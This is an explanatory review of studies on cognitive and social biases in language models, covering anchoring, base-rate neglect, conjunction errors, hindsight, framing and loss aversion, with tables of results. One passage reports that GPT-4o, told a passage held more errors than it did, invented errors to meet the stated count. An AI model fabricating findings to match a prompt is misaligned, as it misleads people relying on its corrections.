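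Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated the research in five experiments on GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). The first experiment tested only the estimates, in 420 sessions with each model. Before the models were told who had operated, they put the probability that the man was the doctor at a median of 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude. Afterwards, both put the probability that whoever had operated was the doctor close to 100%. Vitali and Banaji judge that the models did about as well as people but were more rigid, since they almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero.

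Three pilot experiments tested how the models judged Person X. The first used the surgery question, and the second replaced the doctor with a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. People had been roughly neutral about Person X in those cases, but both models still condemned the statement. In the third, the models divided an imaginary 30 cents between themselves and Person X, who had said either that the man was more likely to be the doctor or that the two were equally likely.

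The fifth experiment combined the tasks in 840 sessions per model. Each model estimated the chance that a man or a woman who had spoken to air traffic control was a pilot, answered unrelated trivia questions, and then rated Person X's statement about doctors.

| | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "equally likely" (first pilot) | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Average rating of Person X, from 1 to 7 (first pilot) | 2.28 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
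| Gift to Person X for "man more likely" (third pilot) | $0.04 | $0.14 | $0.00 |
| Gift to Person X for "equally likely" (third pilot) | $0.10 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Median ratings of Person X after own estimates (fifth experiment) | 3 to 4 | 2 | 1 |

Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models share the human hypocrisy and exaggerate it. The models do condemn Person X more strongly, but their own estimates make the charge of hypocrisy less convincing than it is for people. If nurses never operate, then anyone who has operated is a doctor, a man and a woman who have both operated are equally likely to be doctors, and Person X is wrong. When Claude was asked about nurses before anything else in the first experiment, it then gave a probability of exactly 100% that the person was a doctor in all 210 sessions, whether a man or a woman had operated. The belief that nurses never operate is false, but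 given that belief, "equally likely" is the Bayesian answer and Person X deserves a low rating for accuracy. Cao and colleagues also asked people about resuscitation, which both doctors and nurses perform. That kind of evidence would test the models better, because the base rate would still matter.

Cao and colleagues offer a different defence of the people who condemned Person X. Both a sexist and a statistician might say that the man is more likely to be a doctor, so a listener who thinks sexists are more common could reasonably infer that Person X is sexist. This could justify a low rating for fairness, but it does less to justify a low rating for accuracy, since a true statement is accurate whoever makes it.

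The two standards conflict, however these two models are judged. A developer who trained a model to give 80% for both the man and the woman would remove a societal bias but add a cognitive one, because the model would ignore a relevant base rate. Restoring the base rate would bring back the unequal treatment. The hospital could avoid the choice by looking up who has a medical licence, but without such evidence somebody has to decide which standard takes priority. The law has already made that decision for criminal trials, where, as Cao and colleagues note, it forbids using group membership to assess guilt, even if doing so might improve accuracy.

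Equal treatment can also produce mistakes. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the United States military draft, which applies only to men. A model that answers as if it applied to everyone is wrong about the law. The researchers tested ten models on 16,000 questions, including many where the group matters, and found that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can recognise such differences but fall back on treating everyone the same, because working out which differences matter is harder. Splitting the task into recognising differences and deciding which ones matter improved results on four benchmarks. If this explanation is right, the rule that protects against societal bias works here as a heuristic in Tversky and Kahneman's sense.

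### One problem or two

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, treat cognitive and societal bias as one "sociocognitive" problem. They discuss racial stereotypes, models' preference for their own writing, and the classic errors of judgement, and they call for a public registry to track them all. They argue that models acquired many of these patterns from people, but that others, such as a preference for machine-written over human-written text, probably don't come from the training data. They also argue that training on human preferences teaches a model to state the unbiased answer without removing the association that drives its decisions.

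Many of the patterns plausibly have a common origin in human writing. Dentella and colleagues also trace both cognitive and societal bias to patterns of word use in the training text, but they want to keep the two separate, partly because they think only societal bias clearly ought to be removed. The conflict over base rates is another reason to separate them, because a single "bias" score would hide that improving a model on one standard had made it worse on the other.

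Social associations can also respond differently from other associations to the same change. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran Bai and colleagues' word test with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning cut the average score for 15 stereotypes from 0.59 to 0.18 in Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Reasoning had no significant effect in any model on associations with neutral words such as "cause", which tends to appear near bad things, and "restore", which tends to appear near good ones. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning draws on values about social groups that developers taught the models. The neutral words don't test for cognitive bias, though, so the result shows only that social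 content is treated differently from other content.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also claim that many biases grow with each generation of models. One of the studies they cite is the published version of Bai and colleagues' work. In the preprint, word-association scores rose with model size, but bias in decisions did not. All eight models were also available at the same time, so the comparison is mainly between large and small models and is weak evidence about old and new ones. A higher score may also partly reflect better knowledge of stereotypes. Bai and colleagues say they would not necessarily want a score of zero, because such a model might be unable to recognise a stereotype. The results for Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 are further evidence against steady growth, at least on this test.

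Training after pretraining (post-training) seems to reduce the more open forms of societal bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with post-training did. The commentary acknowledges that open bias has fallen, and its claim that bias has grown is mostly about hidden bias.

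It is hard to defend a general claim that reasoning errors are growing. GPT-4 avoided the tempting wrong answers that earlier models had given, and Ge and colleagues found that wording in terms of gains or losses hardly affected reasoning models. Dentella and colleagues say that newer models have fewer cognitive biases, although the only study they cite for this is from 2023. More reasoning can also reduce errors within a single model. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested models on images of repeated elements, one of which had been altered, and the models often reported the value that would fit the pattern. Raising ChatGPT-5.3's reasoning effort to an intermediate setting cut this error from 93.2% to about 40%. But the decline isn't uniform, as GPT-4.1's large framing gap shows.

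The proposed registry could settle the question for each bias by running the same tests on every new model. It would need to report cognitive and societal biases separately, because a combined score could stay the same while reasoning errors fell and hidden stereotyping rose.

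## Errors of belief: anchors, base rates, conjunctions and hindsight

Errors of belief are the easiest place to check whether newer models reason better than older ones, because the answer is a number and the rules of probability limit what it can be. Psychologists have studied four of these errors closely. An irrelevant number can pull an estimate towards it, striking evidence can make people forget how rare something is, a detailed description can seem more probable than one part of it, and an outcome can seem to have been predictable once people know it.

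Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, for all four errors. Jhang mainly wanted to know whether models do better when they give five weighted estimates instead of one, but also collected ordinary single answers for comparison, which are the results that matter here.

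### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. The people then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop on 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop on 65. The spin is not evidence about the United Nations, so under Bayes' rule it should not change the estimate.

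Anchoring is reliable when people first compare the quantity with the anchor. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had participants compare thirteen objects with thirteen random numbers on the same scale, and each number still influenced the later estimate for its object. The effect seems less reliable when a number merely happens to be nearby. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, cites a 2008 study that found an effect of such numbers and a much larger replication that found none.

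Researchers measure the pull of an anchor with an anchoring index. They collect one estimate after a high anchor and one after a low anchor, then divide the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors. The index is 0 for somebody who ignores the anchors and 1 for somebody who repeats them. For the wheel of fortune it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range for people as 0.4 to 0.6.

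Jhang uses a version with logarithms, in which doubling an estimate counts as much as halving it:

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 66.7, which are too high and too low by a factor of 1.5. If a model answers 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one, the log index is ln(110/95)/ln(150/66.7), or about 0.18. The ordinary index is also about 0.18, because the anchors are fairly close together. The two indices differ more when the anchors are extreme. With anchors of 1,000 and 10 and estimates of 200 and 50, the log index is 0.30 and the ordinary index is 0.15, because the large numbers dominate the ordinary index.

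### When following an anchor is rational

A number from a good source is evidence, so a model should use it. Suppose the model's own estimate is typically off by s and the source is typically off by t. If the two errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the best combination gives the source's number a weight of s²/(s² + t²). When the model knows as much as the source, that weight is one half, so an anchoring index of 0.5 would be correct. The index should be near 0 for a model that already knows the answer and near 1 for a model that knows nothing. A random number has no bearing on the quantity, so its correct weight is 0 however little the model knows.

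We therefore can't call an index a bias until we know whether the anchor was informative. Jhang presents the same two numbers as the output of an unrelated random-number generator in one version of the prompt and as figures from a "reliable reference source" in the other. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, similarly separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and also varies how the anchor enters the prompt.

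In other tests, an answer that moves toward the anchor may not be an error. Huang and colleagues, for example, ask whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. People who ask such questions usually pick a plausible number, so a reader who knows little about fjords could reasonably take 2,500 as a hint.

### Why the anchoring studies disagree

Huang and colleagues' test set, SynAnchors, contains 100 questions drafted by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and selected and checked by people. Sixty begin with a higher-or-lower comparison like the one about fjords. In the other forty, an unrelated sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question such as how much a pelican weighs. Most of the eleven models answered every version 100 times. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the difference in answers was both statistically significant and large, which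 meant an index above 0.4 for the comparison questions and a change of more than 20% for the unrelated sentences.

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Unrelated-sentence questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

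The two smallest models, which are not in the table, showed anchoring on nearly 60% of all questions. Larger models and reasoning models showed less, though none was free of it. Some of the remaining effect may not be anchoring, because Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each index, which counts an estimate that moved away from the anchor the same as one that moved towards it. Their measure for the unrelated sentences also ignores direction.

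Lou and Sun (2026) were more pessimistic. According to Jhang's summary, anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models, even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor. But Huang and colleagues point out that Lou and Sun's anchors included facts and expert opinions. A stronger model that moves towards an expert's figure may be weighing evidence properly, unlike one that moves towards a number from a slot machine. The findings of both studies could be correct for what they measured.

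The model's prior knowledge matters at least as much. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on general-knowledge questions and on invented quantities, such as facts about commodities that don't exist. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities, where the model roughly repeated the anchor. Both results match the weighting formula if the anchor is treated as a hint, since the model knew the real answers and could know nothing about the invented ones. People score about 0.49 and are pulled toward the anchor even when they know something about the answer. A better test would use quantities that a model partly knows, but the study did not include any.

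Larger models may therefore do well on SynAnchors partly because they know more facts. Huang and colleagues tried to choose questions that models couldn't answer from memory, but this gets harder every year. When Jhang drew 30 of 50 questions from SynAnchors in late 2026, preliminary screening showed that GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew too many of the answers for a proper test.

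It is also unclear whether reasoning itself reduces anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated price negotiations in which artificial sellers tried to anchor the other party, and found that reasoning models were less susceptible. But this comparison and the one in the table are between different models, which differ in much more than reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) instead varied how much each model could reason about business scenarios, testing Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Of six biases, only anchoring went in the human direction, and extra reasoning did not reduce it.

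Kraishan's result covers only five anchoring scenarios and fairly short reasoning. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens whatever limit Kraishan set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at most. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000 at every setting, which left little variation to study. Much longer reasoning might still help, particularly if the model used it to work out an estimate from what it knows.

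Measured anchoring also depends on the experimenter's choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, varying the model family, system prompt, question, distance of the anchor, how the prompt introduced the anchor, and treatment of outliers. The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to strongly positive. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different developers, report consistent human-like anchoring in all of them, and leave out the many combinations that showed something else.

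Even the meaning of "anchoring" varies between papers. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports "anchoring" in nine recent models, but uses the word to mean a preference for whatever appears first on a page of search results. That is a position effect, unrelated to how numbers influence estimates.

### Anchoring in recent models

The clearest evidence on current models comes from Jhang's random-number version. A random anchor gives no information about the answer, so following it is an error even when a model has little other information. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both had small average anchoring indices. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this is weak evidence of resistance to anchoring, because a model that can already recall the answer would not need an anchor.

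The older open models in the same test differed widely. Qwen3-8B, a small model that Jhang ran without reasoning, had an index of about 0.95. With anchors that differ by a factor of 2.25, its estimate after the high number was typically more than twice its estimate after the low one, although the prompt attributed both numbers to a random generator. This is anchoring by any definition, and it is about twice as strong as in people. The index for gpt-oss-120B was 0.04, which corresponds to a difference of about 3% between the two estimates.

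In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the same gpt-oss-120B had an index of about 0.95 on invented quantities. One model can therefore look almost immune to anchoring or almost entirely subject to it, depending on the experiment. The two experiments differed both in what the model could know and in what the prompt said about the number, so we can't tell which difference mattered more. Asking about invented quantities while telling the model that the anchor is random would separate the two.

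In practical work, most anchors are at least partly informative. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied eight models as graders of text. Adding earlier scores and related information to the prompt lowered the ratings that seven of them gave. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings fell the most, by about 0.7 points. These drops can't be attributed to the scores alone, because the prompt also included the related information, and presenting the text as a revision had its own effect.

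An earlier score is evidence about quality, and a grader working alone might be right to use it. But when the second grade is meant to be an independent opinion, using the earlier score counts the first grader's view twice. Suppose the first grader gives a text 4 points, and the second would have given it 8 but gives it 7 after seeing the 4. The average is then 5.5 instead of 6.

A stated number can also work as an instruction. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models a specific count of the language errors in a passage that was either two too high or two too low. The four GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shifted their reported counts by 3.3 to 3.7 errors out of a possible 4. In one case, GPT-4o was told that a passage with four errors had six, and it found one of the real errors and invented five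 more. The two Gemini models shifted by only 0.1 to 0.2, but they reported too few errors under every prompt, so their stability may not reflect better judgement. The experiment can't distinguish anchoring from obedience, because the prompt ordered the models to find the stated number of errors. In either case, the invented errors harm anyone relying on the corrections.

### Base rates

People often neglect base rates, as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did when they ignored whether a pool contained 30 or 70 engineers. Most tests on models use problems that supply every number, and medical testing is the usual example. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it but also gives a false alarm for 10% of those who don't. The question is how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease.

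Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Another 9,900 don't have it, and 990 of them test positive. Only 90 of the 1,080 people with a positive result are ill, or 8.33%. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives (1/99) × (90/10) = 1/11, which is the same probability, one in twelve. Someone who neglects the base rate starts by treating illness and health as equally likely, gets odds of 9 to 1, and answers 90%.

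Someone could also answer 90% in this problem by simply repeating the test's detection rate. The two mistakes give different answers with Jhang's second set of figures, where the test detects 80% of cases and gives false alarms for 5% of healthy people. With a 1% base rate, the correct answer is 13.9%, but starting from even odds gives 94% and repeating the detection rate gives 80%.

One wrong answer might just be bad arithmetic, so Jhang also varied the base rate. For the first test, base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% give correct answers of 8.33%, 50% and 79.41%, but somebody who ignores base rates says 90% each time. On a scale of log odds, Bayes' rule is a simple sum:

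ln(odds after the test) = ln(odds before the test) + ln(detection rate / false-alarm rate)

If a model follows the rule, its answers plotted against the base rate on this scale lie on a line with a slope of 1. If it ignores the base rate completely, the slope is 0. A model could have the right slope and still be wrong by a constant amount, so Jhang also measured how far the answers were from the correct probability.

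All five of Jhang's models, including the small Qwen3-8B, had slopes near 1 and small errors. The models showed so little base-rate neglect in the preliminary round that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests. Memorization is unlikely to explain these results, because Jhang wrote the scenarios for the study.

Those scenarios set the figures out neatly. In a follow-up, Jhang put them into prose stories, and models that answered without reasoning did much worse. Their single answers were off by an average of 11 percentage points for Google's Gemma 4 26B, 16 for GPT-4o mini, 24 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 and 26 for Qwen3-8B. These averages include answers on some unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, which may have made the task harder. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120B was off by less than a tenth of a point.

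Some of these errors involve no weighing of evidence. When Qwen3-8B answered on the ordinary scale of 0 to 100, its answer matched one of the percentages in the story in 14 of 32 trials. The matching number could be the detection rate, which resembles base-rate neglect, or the base rate, which is the opposite mistake.

These tests include every number the model needs, whereas a doctor or loan officer usually has to notice that a base rate matters and then find it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at a similar step in Vitali and Banaji's experiments. They reasoned correctly, but from the false assumption that nurses never perform surgery, and good arithmetic doesn't prevent that kind of mistake.

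### Conjunctions

The best-known conjunction error concerns Linda, a fictional woman whose description makes her sound like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller. Most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general, the probability of A and B together can't exceed the probability of A or the probability of B.

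GPT-3 made the same error about Linda in Binz and Schulz's tests, but the problem is now so well known that a model's answer to it tells us little. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, used forecasts of the 2020 American presidential election instead. People and GPT-5 (in its matched personas) judged combinations, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, as well as the single states described earlier. Jhang reports violation rates of 18.8% for GPT-5's judgements and 58.5% for people's.

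GPT-5's training data presumably included the result of that election, so its forecasts are not comparable with those of people who answered before the vote. The comparison of violations is still fair, because the rule applies whatever the separate probabilities are. Almost one violation in five is a high rate for a model whose estimates for a state's two candidates added up to almost exactly 1.

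GPT-5 made only single violations, in which the combination seems more probable than one of its parts. People also made double violations, in which it seems more probable than both. Imannezhad and colleagues note that GPT-5's pattern fits an early "quantum" model of human judgement, in which a person considers the more probable event first and the other one second. Under that model, the combination can seem more probable than the less probable event, but never more probable than the other. ("Quantum" refers to the mathematics, in which the order of questions can matter, not to physics in the brain.)

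A much simpler process would produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge estimates the chance of two events both happening by averaging their probabilities. If one event has a 90% chance and the other a 30% chance, the judge gives the combination 60%, which is above the lower figure and below the higher one. An average never exceeds both of its parts, so this judge would also make only single violations. GPT-5's answers are therefore compatible with the quantum model but aren't much evidence for it.

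Jhang wrote new characters modeled on Linda. One of them, Tomasz, goes hiking nearly every weekend with a camera and a field guide and keeps a list of the birds he has seen. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that he drives a long-haul truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. The test is whether this is higher than the probability the model gives that he drives a long-haul truck, regardless of whether he belongs to a club. Jhang asked for the probabilities both in separate conversations, where a model can't compare its answers, and together in one conversation.

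When asked for each rating in a separate conversation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its higher reasoning setting) rated the combination as less probable on average than its unlikely part, as the rule requires, though an average can hide violations for individual characters. Asking for all the ratings in one conversation moved the answers further in the right direction, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and just over 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three shifts are below the 5 points Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest difference worth caring about.

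The separate conversations are closer to ordinary use, since few users ask about a whole and its parts in the same message. The improvement since GPT-3 is still clear, and Jhang cites work by Zhu and Griffiths (2024) in which larger models gave incoherent probabilities less often. The next section describes biases in choice that instead grow with model size.

### Hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was. A judgement about what was foreseeable should use only the information available at the time. This matters in court, for example, when a jury that knows a patient died has to decide whether the doctor should have seen the danger.

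Testers check for hindsight bias by comparing a model's estimates in two conversations. In one, the model reads about a situation and predicts how likely an outcome is. In the other, it reads about the same situation, learns that the outcome occurred, and estimates how likely it would have seemed beforehand. The model has hindsight bias if the second estimate is systematically higher.

Jhang used everyday situations from a public data set, each with two possible outcomes, and disclosed each outcome in a separate conversation. Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance of the first outcome and a 50% chance of the second. When it is told that the first occurred, it estimates that the chance had been 52%. When it is told that the second occurred, it estimates 58%. The hindsight effect is the average of the two increases, 12 and 8 points, which is 10 points. Another version disclosed the outcome and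 then asked for the probability of the outcome itself. A high answer is correct there because the model should use the disclosed information.

When told to set the outcome aside, the recent models showed the reverse of hindsight bias. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave lower probabilities after learning the outcome than before. Gemini's estimates fell by about 2 points on average at its lower reasoning setting and 4 at its higher one. These effects are small but systematic, and they still violate the standard that knowing the outcome should not change the estimate. A model that understates how foreseeable an accident was would favour a careless doctor, whereas a jury with hindsight bias would punish a careful one.

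The models may have overcorrected when told to disregard the outcome. Jhang partly tested this explanation by removing the instruction to set the outcome aside. The estimates rose by 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but by only 0.9 for Gemini at the higher setting, which leaves about 3 of Gemini's 4 points unexplained. Jhang suggests that the wording of the question, noise in the original predictions or the models' familiarity with a public data set might have contributed.

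The direction may also depend on the material. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models judged medical case histories with and without later events, and their judgements shifted in a way that fits ordinary hindsight bias. A case history gives a model many more earlier details to reinterpret in light of what followed than an everyday situation described in a sentence or two.

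Models also have a form of hindsight that no prompt can remove. If an event happened before the training text ends, the model may have read about the result, and telling it to imagine an earlier date does not erase what it learned. Jhang cites research by Li and colleagues (2026) on the limits of this simulated ignorance in forecasting. A company that tests a forecasting model on past elections may be measuring the model's memory, and can avoid this only by using events that happened after the training text was collected.

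## Distorted choices: framing and loss aversion

Larger models have become better at judging probabilities, but their choices have changed less steadily. Among models released from 2022 to 2024, the newer and larger ones tended to make more humanlike and less consistent choices. Many models from 2025 and 2026 instead choose the option with the highest average payoff, at least in simple gambles.

### The same money described twice

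Most tests of risky choice draw on prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In one of their problems, a person receives 1,000 on top of whatever she owns, then chooses between a sure gain of 500 and a coin flip that pays 1,000 or nothing. In another, she receives 2,000, then chooses between a sure loss of 500 and a coin flip that costs her 1,000 or nothing. Most people took the sure gain in the first problem and the coin flip in the second.

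| Money received first | After the sure option | After the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000 |

The final amounts are identical, so anyone who cares only about how much money she ends up with faces the same choice twice. Preferring the sure option one time and the gamble the other violates invariance. This is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by wording alone.

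### The value function and lambda

Prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than by their final wealth. A gain of x has the value x^α, and a loss of x has the value −λx^α. An α below 1 means that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. λ is the weight of a loss relative to a gain of the same size, and a λ above 1 is loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) gives the standard human estimates as about 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. In the theory, people also misweigh probabilities, but this matters less for coin flips.

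With an α of 0.88, doubling an amount multiplies its value by only 2^0.88, or 1.84. A 50% chance of gaining 1,000 is therefore worth 92% as much as a sure gain of 500, so the sure gain is preferable. A 50% chance of losing 1,000 is 92% as bad as a sure loss of 500, so the gamble is preferable. Because λ multiplies both losses equally, it doesn't affect the choice, and a framing effect of this kind is not evidence of loss aversion.

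To measure lambda, a tester needs a bet with both a gain and a loss. Suppose a coin flip wins $6 or loses $5, for an average gain of $0.50. The amounts are so similar that α hardly matters and can be set to 1. For someone with a lambda of 1.5, a $5 loss weighs as much as a $7.50 gain, so the bet is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 7.50, or −$0.75, and she refuses it. Anyone with a lambda above 6/5, or 1.2, would also refuse.

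Ordinary caution does not easily explain the refusal. In expected utility theory, an extra dollar can matter less to a richer person, and economists often model this with a logarithmic utility function. Such a person with wealth W accepts the bet if (W + 6)(W − 5) is greater than W², which is true whenever she has more than $30.

Psychologists disagree about how loss averse people are, and some doubt that losses weigh more than gains at all when only a few dollars are at stake. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), which tests whether models copy loss aversion from scientific papers, cites three analyses of the human research. The average lambda was 1.96 across 150 studies in the first, 1.31 across 17 studies in the second, and 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size in the third. Someone with either of the first two values would refuse the $6 bet, but someone with the third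 would accept it. A model with a lambda of 1.1 therefore resembles people by the third estimate but not by the first.

### Twelve models and sixteen questions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 16 questions from human psychology to 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They tested a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each family. Ten questions tested beliefs, including base-rate neglect, anchoring and the conjunction error. The other six tested preferences.

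Each model answered each question 100 times. The researchers classed an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility or Bayes' rule, as human-like if it was the mistake most people make, and otherwise as neither. The table gives the percentages of rational and human-like answers from the four large models to the preference questions.

| Preference question (rational / human-like) | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
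|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1979 framing pair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Loss aversion | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| Misweighing probabilities | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Judging one decision in isolation | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Avoiding unknown odds | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Inconsistent impatience | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

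GPT-4 shows why framing and loss aversion need separate tests: it switched every time on the framing pair but never showed loss aversion.

More advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

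Across the four families, the newer large models gave human-like answers about preferences 27 percentage points more often than the older ones, and rational answers about beliefs 41 points more often. The evidence on size alone is weaker. Large models gave rational answers about preferences 33 points less often than small models of the same generation, but the 22-point rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. Six questions are also a narrow basis for a general claim about preferences.

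The label "rational" also leaves out some consistent answers. A model that chose the coin flip in both halves of the framing pair would count as neither rational nor human-like, although it would be just as consistent as one that took the sure option twice. Switching between the halves is hard to defend because both were in the same prompt. Three of the four large models contradicted themselves within a single reply, although the prompt told them to treat the scenarios as completely separate.

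Two tasks closer to real finance showed a similar split. In the first, models forecast a series in which each value keeps a fixed fraction of the previous value's distance from the average. If that fraction is 0.4 and the latest value is 50 above average, the best forecast for the next value is 20 above. Someone who thinks the fraction is 0.7 will forecast 35 above. People tend to overestimate the fraction, and so did the small models. The large models were nearly right about the next value but not about the value five steps ahead, and they did worse when the prompt included the formula. In the second task, models saw charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The larger models' investments generally depended more on the visually striking parts of the chart, as people's do.

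Bini and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs. Both gains were modest, and the second was only marginally significant. On the three questions taken from prospect theory, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help further. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. Bini and colleagues suspect information overload, but the summary also described the human answers in detail, and the models may have copied those answers despite the warning.

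### What newer models do

All 12 models date from 2022 to 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Tests by Ge and colleagues suggest that the trend towards human-like choices did not continue in reasoning models. The tests compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the highest average payoff. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with this chooser's at 0.86 or higher, while those of the leading conversational models stayed below 0.5. Neither group closely matched the 360 people who took the same test. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. The conversational models reacted to gain and loss wording considerably more than people did.

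Models that answer without reasoning still show large framing effects. In Chandramouli and Gernand's four scenarios, all six models chose the safe option less often when the wording changed from gains to losses. The drop ranged from 27 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off) to 79 points (Llama 4 Maverick). Models could also read cards with more details about the options before choosing. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap between the two wordings fell from 62 points to 4. GPT-4o mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four. Most of the cards counted against the risky option, so a smaller gap may partly reflect a general shift towards the safe option.

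Reasoning doesn't seem to stop framing from changing a model's advice. When Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on high-stakes decisions, Qwen3-VL-235B wrote out its reasoning and still changed its advice with the wording in 21.6% of cases, the lowest rate of the seven. GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4%. The most common change was from "uncertain", when the prompt gave the chance of success, to "no", when it gave the chance of failure. Perhaps a calculation can settle a choice between two sums of money, while wording has more influence on a decision about whether to have a treatment. The section on fairness covers a related change of wording, between asking whom to admit and whom to reject.

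Loss aversion is weak in recent models. Marks and Vollberg offered nine models bets of £0.20 to £12 and estimated lambda, the weight given to losses relative to gains, at between 0.88 and 1.59. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the better average payoff and at most 10% of the time when it had the worse one. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports a lambda of about 1 for the reasoning versions of Qwen3.

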